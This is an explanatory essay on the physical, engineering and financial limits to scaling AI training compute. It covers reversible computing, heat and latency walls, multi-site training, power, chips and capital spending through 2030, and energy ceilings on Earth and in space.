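Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which never loses information, could go below it. An ordinary AND gate is irreversible, but a circuit called the Toffoli gate can compute AND and keep its inputs. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. Toffoli gates alone are enough for any logical calculation.

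A reversible calculation piles up intermediate results that an ordinary computer would erase. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to clear them away. The machine runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a reversible step can write any number of bits into blank memory while giving off as little heat as one likes, but that blank memory is a physical resource that something had to prepare. A machine that runs for years and reuses its memory must eventually give off at least Landauer's minimum heat for the answers it overwrites, though not for the intermediate steps. It must also give off heat when it corrects random errors, because correcting an error means erasing it.

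A reversible electronic circuit raises the voltage on a wire gradually and then returns most of the energy to the supply. An ordinary transistor charges the wire abruptly and later dumps the charge, which turns the energy into heat. The energy a reversible circuit loses per operation falls roughly in proportion to its switching speed, so a circuit running at a tenth of the speed wastes about a tenth as much. Matching the faster circuit's output would then take ten times as much hardware, which makes sense only when chips are cheap compared with electricity. In 2023 they were not, since by Ho and colleagues' calculation, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth of the chip's price.

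According to Lloyd, engineers had already built electronic circuits with reversible logic by 2000 that gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Quantum computers also use reversible gates, although the ones he described handled fewer than ten quantum bits. Ho and colleagues still considered the method very hard to use in ordinary digital chips because designers would have to rework whole circuits to keep signals synchronized. Reversible components therefore work in the laboratory, but the technology remains far from replacing an AI chip.

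### Distance and heat

Light travels 15 cm in one cycle of a 2 GHz clock. Signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of that speed, so they cover 10 cm. A large chip is about 3 cm across, but a rack is much longer than 10 cm, so chips at opposite ends of it cannot exchange a signal within one cycle. A faster clock shortens these distances and shrinks the region that can work in step.

Moving data also takes more energy than calculating with it. In the measurements that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 J), while sending a single bit across a chip takes about 600 and fetching one from main memory about 5,000. Both delay and energy are reasons to pack a computer as tightly as possible.

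Heat makes it hard to pack many circuits close together. A computer makes heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. If a solid cube of circuits doubles in width, it makes eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square centimetre.

The H100 draws 700 W and has an area of 8.14 square centimetres, so it gives off about 86 W of heat per square centimetre. If engineers stacked about 73 such chips and cooled the stack only from the top, the top would have to give off as much heat per square centimetre as the surface of the Sun. They could run channels of liquid between the layers, but the channels would take up room and push the circuits apart again.

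Cooling equipment is improving. According to ServeTheHome, Rubin racks use liquid that enters at 45 °C, and their computing trays have no fans. Liquid this warm can often release its heat to the outside air without a refrigeration unit, which leaves more of a site's power for calculation. This gain in efficiency doesn't change the relation between volume and surface.

Builders therefore spread chips over a large area and connect them with cables. The distance matters when training a large model, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but it hardly matters for many small, separate jobs.

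### The latency wall

A model is trained on batches of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. For each batch, the computer works through the model's layers in order and then in reverse to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) should change. It updates the parameters before starting the next batch.

Thousands of chips can share the work within a layer or a batch. But a layer can't begin until the previous layer has finished, and a batch can't begin until the previous batch has updated the parameters, so adding chips can't make these steps run in parallel.

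Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run can be given the delays in computing and moving data. In their simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications of large tables of numbers on the way forward and two on the way back. Each multiplication takes at least a time *t*, however small the chip's share of the work, because the chip needs time to start the job and the network needs time to deliver the results. A batch therefore takes at least 4*Lt* for a model with *L* layers.

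They also assumed 20 tokens of data per parameter, a ratio from a well-known scaling law. A model with *N* parameters and batches of *b* tokens then needs 20*N*/*b* batches, so

shortest training time = 4*Lt* × 20*N*/*b* = 80*NLt*/*b*

They set *t* to 9 microseconds. They had measured about 4.5 microseconds for the smallest jobs inside an NVIDIA A100 chip, and network delays add a similar amount. They also assumed 100 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run. Each batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 2.2 billion batches, or 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. That is enough data for a model with 430 trillion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run uses about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

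Latency is the delay before a signal from one part of a computer reaches another. The latency wall is the point beyond which adding chips would only make them spend more time waiting for signals.

Efficiency falls well before that. As a cluster grows, each chip gets a smaller share of the calculation but has almost as much data to exchange, so the links between chips fill up. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI hardware, treats this as a separate "wall", reached when the chips need to exchange more data than the network's layout can carry. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, the decline starts at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the H100. Past this point, adding chips still speeds up training, but each chip does less useful work.

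They also simulated better hardware and larger batches. For models that use all their parameters on every token, the table gives the size at which a three-month run starts to lose efficiency noticeably.

| Assumption | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 chips and ordinary networks | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| All chips linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10^29 |
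| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| No new hardware, but batches that grow faster with the model | 3 × 10^33 |

Better hardware raises the limit by at most about three orders of magnitude, and only if delay and link speed improve together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered a tenfold cut in delay close to the most that anything like present technology could achieve. Distance is one reason. A signal can travel 1.8 km through fibre in 9 microseconds but only 180 m in 0.9 microseconds, so chips that exchange results at every layer would all have to be in the same building or neighbouring ones.

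NVIDIA has moved partly in this direction. The H100 servers in the simulations each joined 8 chips by fast links, while a Rubin rack joins 72. ServeTheHome reports that Rubin also shortens the delay when one chip signals another.

The wall is much less precise than a physical constant. Its position depends on the squares of *b*/*L*, the length of the run and 1/*t*, so a threefold error in any of them moves it by about one order of magnitude. The paper treats its estimate as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. A developer could also quadruple the limit by training for six months instead of three.

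A developer would probably run out of money before reaching the latency wall. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100 chips, a twentieth of the size of the wall, would have cost over a trillion dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is ten times the size at which H100 clusters lose efficiency, but a hundredth of the size of the wall.

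### Training across several sites

Even though microseconds matter, developers can train one model in several cities by choosing carefully what they send over the long links. With data parallelism, each site keeps a full copy of the model and works on its own part of every batch. The chips inside a site exchange results at every layer, but the sites need to combine theirs only once per batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to a way to connect the sites, using the large amount of unused optical fibre already in the ground in the United States.

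Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP over about 100 days. By Epoch AI's count, that is a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time of its analysis.

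Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. The updates contain so much data that sending them brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. Sending them that fast would require links of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Since each batch takes nearly 5 seconds to process, combining the results would lengthen training by 5% at most. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

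The example works because the batches are large. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per batch, so the whole run needs only 1.8 million updates, and distance adds about 12 hours in total. With the 4 million tokens per batch that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, the same data would need 500 million updates, and distance alone would add about 139 days.

Larger batches would also move the latency wall. Using a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 2 × 10^31 to nearly 2 × 10^36 FLOP. Their most optimistic case was 3 × 10^36 FLOP, which they noted would take more energy than the world uses in a year.

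However, batches can't grow indefinitely. The model learns from a batch by estimating which change to its parameters would reduce its errors, and a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is good enough that adding more data to the batch is mostly wasteful.

Nobody has shown that this point lies as high as 1.1 billion tokens. That figure extrapolates from smaller experiments, in which the critical batch size grew with the square root of the amount of data. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth as many. Even 63 million would put the wall at about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, if the model could have 100 layers and still learn as well at that size. The original figure of 2 × 10^31 therefore looks too low, but finding out by how much would take experiments that nobody has done at the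 necessary scale.

Multi-site training already exists on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and in 2025 NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart, as Epoch AI reports. NVIDIA has also added support for it to its training software because, it says, single sites have limited power, cooling and space.

Other methods reduce the exchanges further. With DiLoCo, each site makes many updates on its own before the sites combine their results. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* claims that such methods learn about as fast as standard training, though the company works on decentralised training and so has an interest in the claim. Developers also use a growing share of compute to have models generate data or practise tasks, which separate copies of a model can do with little communication.

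Training over the ordinary internet is harder, because a typical home connection uploads only about 60 million bits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that these training runs are growing about twentyfold a year and could technically reach the size of the largest models, but that they probably won't this decade because the groups behind them are unlikely to gather enough chips.

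## Power, chips and money in this decade

AI developers are far from the limits set by physics. In the next few years, they are more likely to run short of electricity, chips, building sites or money. These limits can be raised, though some take years to raise.

Power, chips and money most directly affect training compute. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

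### Where the growth comes from

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Epoch AI measured these for the largest models released since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of chips 1.41-fold, which together give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. Fitting a trend directly to the same models' compute gives 4.2-fold. The fivefold figure is higher because it covers a later period and fewer models.

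Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. A developer who starts a run is largely stuck with the chips and methods of that day, while a rival who starts later gets better ones. Suppose the effective compute that a new run gets through per year grows as *e*^(*gs*) with its starting date *s*. A run that must finish at date *T* then achieves

*e*^(*gs*) × (*T* − *s*)

This is largest when *T* − *s* = 1/*g*. If the rate grows 3.8-fold a year, *g* is 1.33 and the best length is nine months. If the rate only doubles each year, the best length is 17 months, so a general slowdown would make somewhat longer runs worthwhile.

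Epoch AI also puts the economic limit on the length of a training run at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. It estimates that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to 3.6-fold.

Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but they compete for the same supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the world's stock of NVIDIA chips about 2.3-fold. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can outgrow the world's stock of chips only if the largest runs use a rising share of it.

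The growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the largest runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the observed fivefold. Measured in orders of magnitude, about three-quarters of the growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI likewise finds that spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute since 2010.

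### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It looked at electricity, chips, data and the delays inside a computer as possible limits. For each, it projected the supply from industry plans and past growth, estimated how much one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run this would allow over two to nine months. Many of the inputs were guesses, so it gave each a range and drew values at random from those ranges to see how far the results spread.

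The table gives its results. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware that computes as fast as one H100 chip.

| Constraint | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
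| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded from these ranges that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, then chips, and left open whether anyone would pay for a run that large.

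The estimate for data has the widest range in the table. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, which takes 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Pictures and video might extend the supply, but nobody knows how much they help a model to reason. Models can also write their own training data, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated that using such data might double the compute needed for a given result, and left it out of its totals.

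*But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that shortages of data, power and funding probably won't stop progress. People learn from far less data than AI does and run on about 100 watts, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. This is a good argument against a hard limit but a weaker basis for a forecast about 2030, because nobody knows how long it will take to find methods as efficient as the brain's.

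So far the forecast has held up. At fourfold growth from 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest runs should have reached about 2 × 10^26 in 2025. Grok 4, released that July, used about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would now take only about threefold growth a year. Progress in 2026 is harder to judge because the leading companies seldom publish their training compute.

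The hardware for a much larger training run already exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site ran for nine months as efficiently as the chips that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, it would perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 30 times as many as Grok 4's training took. The site could do no other work during those months.

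### Electricity and the grid

Epoch AI used Llama 3.1 to estimate the power needed for the 2030 run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 chips, which drew 27 MW together with their cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times what Meta used, or 6 GW. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023.

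Epoch AI's estimates suggest that one developer could get 6 GW for a training run in 2030. Epoch started from about 40 GW of capacity at all US data centres in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. Other computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would have about 8 GW. In a later paper, Epoch AI and EPRI, a power industry research institute, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

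Individual sites are growing faster than the study expected. Its range for 2030 was 1 to 5 GW, and the largest sites are already close to the low end. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1.1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 5 GW site would be running before the end of 2028.

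Running all the AI chips sold by January 2026 would take over 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Over a year, 10 GW adds up to 88 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 88 billion kilowatt-hours. By July, Epoch AI estimated AI's power demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. US data centres of every kind averaged about 20 GW in 2024, or 175 TWh over the year, and Epoch AI cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that they will use 400 TWh in 2030.

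The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. A gas power station costs about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, or $2,500 if it captures its carbon, while the H100s that a kilowatt can power cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimates that paying for all the new power stations would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030 because chips get cheaper faster than they get more energy-efficient.

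Time is a bigger obstacle. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but in 2024 the average US project waited about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Transformers took up to two years to arrive, and a new transmission line took about ten years to build. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so it can be ready long before a new line reaches it.

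Some companies therefore buy power directly from a nearby plant, which can cause disputes with other users. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its site in Pennsylvania. Two utilities objected that this let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs, and they asked for a cap of 300 MW.

The grid can grow quickly when there is enough demand, though politics could slow construction. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI therefore thought electricity supply might be easier to expand than chip supply, even though it expected electricity to run short first. In its follow-up a year later, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again judged growth to 2030 feasible. It listed the most likely causes of a slowdown as tight regulation, investors changing their minds, and shortages of chips and energy.

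### Chips, packaging and memory

NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC etches the circuits onto round slices of silicon called wafers, then joins the finished processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base. This second step, called advanced packaging, needs separate factories with specialised equipment and staff.

In 2024, packaging and memory were much tighter constraints on AI chip production than wafers. Epoch AI estimated that the year's H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of circuits. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a year later, and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly sold out until 2026. SK Hynix, the largest maker, expected demand to grow 60% a year, but one analyst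 firm expected output to grow by only 45%.

From these figures Epoch AI projected that the number of AI processors made each year would grow by 30% to 100% annually, and that their speed would rise by about 44% a year. Together, these should multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI puts the actual factor since 2024 at about 2.5, down from about 6 in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

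Memory has not stopped the expansion either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read their memory, had grown 4.1-fold a year. Part of that growth came from faster memory, so the figure is a poor guide to how many memory chips factories can make.

Whether there will be enough chips for one enormous training run depends on how developers divide them. If the total grows 2.3-fold each year from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, it will reach about 420 million at the start of 2030. The study assumed that one company could put 26% of the total into a single run. That would be 109 million, close to the study's central estimate of 100 million.

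That share now looks too high. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that AI's electricity is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If a developer had 10% of the world's chips and used a third of them for training, it would have 14 million training chips at the start of 2030 and would reach the 20 million needed for 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the middle of that year. On these assumptions the forecast is still achievable, but only barely.

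Demand from paying customers may further limit training, because a chip can't serve customers and train a model at the same time. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for the tokens that models produce was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

In autumn 2026, limited supply was holding back at least one large buyer. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside firms delivered data-centre capacity late. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

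### The cost of four more years

In spring 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending (money for long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines) for the year, 77% more than in 2025. By late October, their plans totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald, and they had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter.

If their spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would run as follows:

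| Year | Capital spending of the four firms |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.12 trillion |

The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year, and the world roughly $120 trillion. Spending of $7.1 trillion would equal nearly a quarter of current US output and about 6% of the world's. Even if the US economy grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, that spending would equal nearly a fifth of US output in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

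The four firms' total includes some spending on things other than AI, since Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The total also omits other large builders. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market article, lists $92.5 billion for Oracle, $85.6 billion for SpaceX and $65 billion for two smaller cloud companies, though Oracle's figure is for a financial year ending in May 2027.

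Forecasters already expect slower growth in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four firms is likely, an increase of about 37%. Bank of America expects up to $1.163 trillion from the largest cloud companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Colette Kress of NVIDIA, which sells the chips, is more optimistic. She predicted in August about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026).

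Until recently these companies could pay for everything out of their own profits. By Fitzgerald's count, their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in, and only Microsoft had cash left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, puts the three companies' combined shortfall at $45.2 billion, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier.

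Bank of America forecasts a shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027, which implies that the companies' businesses would bring in about $1 trillion before capital spending. Capital spending above that has to come from savings, lenders, shareholders or new revenue. Five of the largest companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet (Google's parent) planned to raise another $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta another $95 billion.

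Investors are divided about this. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, partly because its search business had grown slowly. The fall wiped out about $500 billion of market value, even though Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft's shares rose about 4%, as Chittum reports. In August, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

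The training run in Epoch AI's forecast needs far less than $7.1 trillion. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, which works out to about $50,000 per H100. If that price keeps falling at the same rate as chip prices, it will be about $10,000 in late 2030, and the computing power of 20 million H100s will cost about $200 billion. A company with Amazon's 2026 budget could afford that, but it could not afford to make its runs five times larger every year afterwards.

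### When spending has to follow revenue

Compute bought in a year equals money spent times compute per dollar, so the growth rates multiply:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

Companies can raise spending faster than revenue for a while by using up savings, borrowing or selling shares, but not forever, because lenders and shareholders want their money back with a return. Once spending only keeps pace with revenue, compute's annual growth factor can be at most 1.49 times that of revenue. If AI revenue then grows no faster than the economy, nearly all growth in compute will come from better chips.

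| Yearly growth in spending | Growth in compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold, as for the largest runs since 2020 | 5.2-fold | 1.4 years |
| 77%, as for the four firms in 2026 | 2.6-fold | 2.4 years |
| 37%, if the four firms spend $1 trillion in 2027 | 2.0-fold | 3.2 years |
| 3%, as in a growing economy | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| none | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |

The second row roughly matches the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of chips sold. The gap between the first two rows is the more pressing problem for developers. Spending on the largest runs has grown much faster than the industry's total spending, so their share of the total has been rising. When that share stops rising, the yearly growth of training compute will fall by about half, from 5.2-fold to 2.6-fold, even if the boom continues.

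*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase in scale that took about six years would then take 20 to 25. This is consistent with the table, where a tenfold increase takes four times as long in the bottom row as in the top one. The date of the slowdown is less certain because it depends on how long investors keep paying.

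Even the bottom row assumes that chips keep improving, and today's kind of transistor has its own limit. Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly since 2023. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips.

### How fast revenue has grown

Spending tied to revenue can still grow very quickly if revenue does. The two largest companies that sell AI models have grown at rates few businesses of any size have managed.

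| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | annual figure in its stock-market filing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | same |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | same |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | updated filing, probably unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | unaudited |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | unnamed source, unaudited |

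The annual figures for Anthropic come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and the nine-month figure from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in an IPO prospectus but not the figures for part of a year. OpenAI is private and does not publish accounts. Its 2024 figure comes from *If Anyone Builds It* and its 2026 figure from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so their combined revenue is only a rough guide.

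Growth has become less steady. Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after rising more than 140% the quarter before. OpenAI's rose nearly 50%. However, at the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is its recent rate of sales extended over a year, was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that OpenAI's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

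The two also differ in how well revenue covers their costs. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, larger than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, on revenue of about $17 billion. (Its reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months came largely from accounting changes in the value of notes that convert into shares.) Anthropic's revenue has outgrown its spending on compute, which has grown fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and reached nearly $10 billion in the quarter.

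At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year. To match capital spending of $7.1 trillion in 2030, their revenue would have to grow 66-fold, or about 2.8-fold a year for four years. That rate has a precedent, since OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the past year and Anthropic's grew faster. But in 2030 customers would be paying AI companies the equivalent of about 12% of all the wages in the world, which Epoch AI put at roughly $60 trillion a year. They would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI had taken over a large part of the work that people now get paid for.

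Epoch AI argued in 2024 that investors could rationally spend trillions if AI became able to replace human labour on that scale. The argument is sound, but that spending depends on a capability that itself depends partly on compute someone has to pay for first.

Anthropic has already made a large bet of this kind. Mint reports that the company's updated filing lists about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The company had $131 billion in hand in October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November, it proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1*, 2026). Most of the remaining money for these commitments would have to come from customers who had not yet bought anything.

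## How far computing could expand on Earth and in space

Even if developers overcome the current shortages of chips, grid connections and money, computers will still need a continuous supply of energy. The next limits on growth would then be how much energy people can capture and how fast they can build the machines to use it.

Forethought, whose ceiling for the energy efficiency of chips is about 6.5 orders of magnitude above present hardware, has also estimated how many more chips the world could run. It measured chip production by energy use and multiplied three factors:

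1. Data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI used 10 to 20% of that, so AI's share was 0.1 to 0.3%. It could perhaps rise 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%.
2. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold.
3. Solar power in space could increase it roughly another billionfold.

The first two factors multiply to 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude, and the third adds about 9 more. Like the chip estimate, these figures come from a rough 2025 note by Forethought that does not account for regulation or rising costs, either of which could stop growth much earlier.

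AI has already used up part of the first factor. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. The world generates about 3,500 GW of electricity on average, so AI's share could be as high as 0.9%. From there, it would have to grow 12- to 35-fold to reach 10 to 30%. All data centres together used nearly 2% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*.

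The second factor looks too high. People use energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Three thousand times that would be half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity could supply only about 270 times present energy use, even if they covered all the land on Earth. Unless panels also cover the oceans or become much more efficient, the ceiling on Earth is probably about a tenth of Forethought's.

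### How long doubling would take

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW is a reasonable starting point for estimating when AI would reach each ceiling. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their maximum rated power, which gives about 12 GW, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. Chips seldom all run at full power, so actual use is lower, but an error of a factor of two would shift the dates by only one doubling time.

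The number of doublings needed to get from 30 GW to a power *P* is

*n* = log₂(*P* / 30 GW)

The table shows how long AI's power use would take to reach each ceiling if it doubled every year. The last column instead assumes growth of 26% a year, the rate the research firm Gartner forecast for the electricity use of all data centres in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026).

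| Ceiling | Power | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 26% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity generated today | 3.5 × 10^12 W | 7 | 21 |
| All energy people use today | 2 × 10^13 W | 9 | 28 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 W | 22 | 66 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 54 | 161 |

The Sun's output is 16 orders of magnitude above 30 GW. Forethought's total is two orders of magnitude lower, mainly because Forethought leaves most of the energy to other users. At one doubling a year, the difference adds less than seven years of growth.

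These dates are not forecasts. Yearly doubling would multiply data centres' electricity use by 16 between 2026 and 2030, while Gartner expects it to just over double. But the table shows that exponential growth in energy use can't last long by historical standards. Even at the slower rate, AI would need the Sun's entire energy output within about two centuries.

More efficient chips would let compute keep growing after the energy supply stopped growing. If chips reached Forethought's efficiency ceiling, compute could double about 22 more times on the same power.

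### Growth beyond one star

If its power use doubled every year, AI would use the Sun's whole output in year 54 and need two Suns in year 55. The nearest other star is 4.2 light years away, so even a machine travelling at the speed of light could not reach it in time. By year 75, AI would need about two million Suns, but only about 130 stars lie within 20 light years of Earth, and most are much dimmer than the Sun.

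Machines that spread outwards in every direction at speed *v* fill a sphere of radius *vt* after time *t*. If each cubic light year contains *n* stars, the number within reach is

*N* = (4/3)*πn*(*vt*)³

A civilisation can't expand faster than light, so the number of stars within its sphere of expansion grows at most with the cube of time. For that number to double, the time since expansion began has to increase by a factor of at least 1.26, the cube root of 2. A civilisation that has been expanding for 100 years therefore needs at least another 26 years for its next doubling, and one that has been expanding for 1,000 years needs at least another 260. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so the growth can't stay exponential. Growth within the Milky Way would slow further, because most of its stars lie in a disc about 1,000 light years thick. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is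 thick, the number of stars grows only with the square of time.

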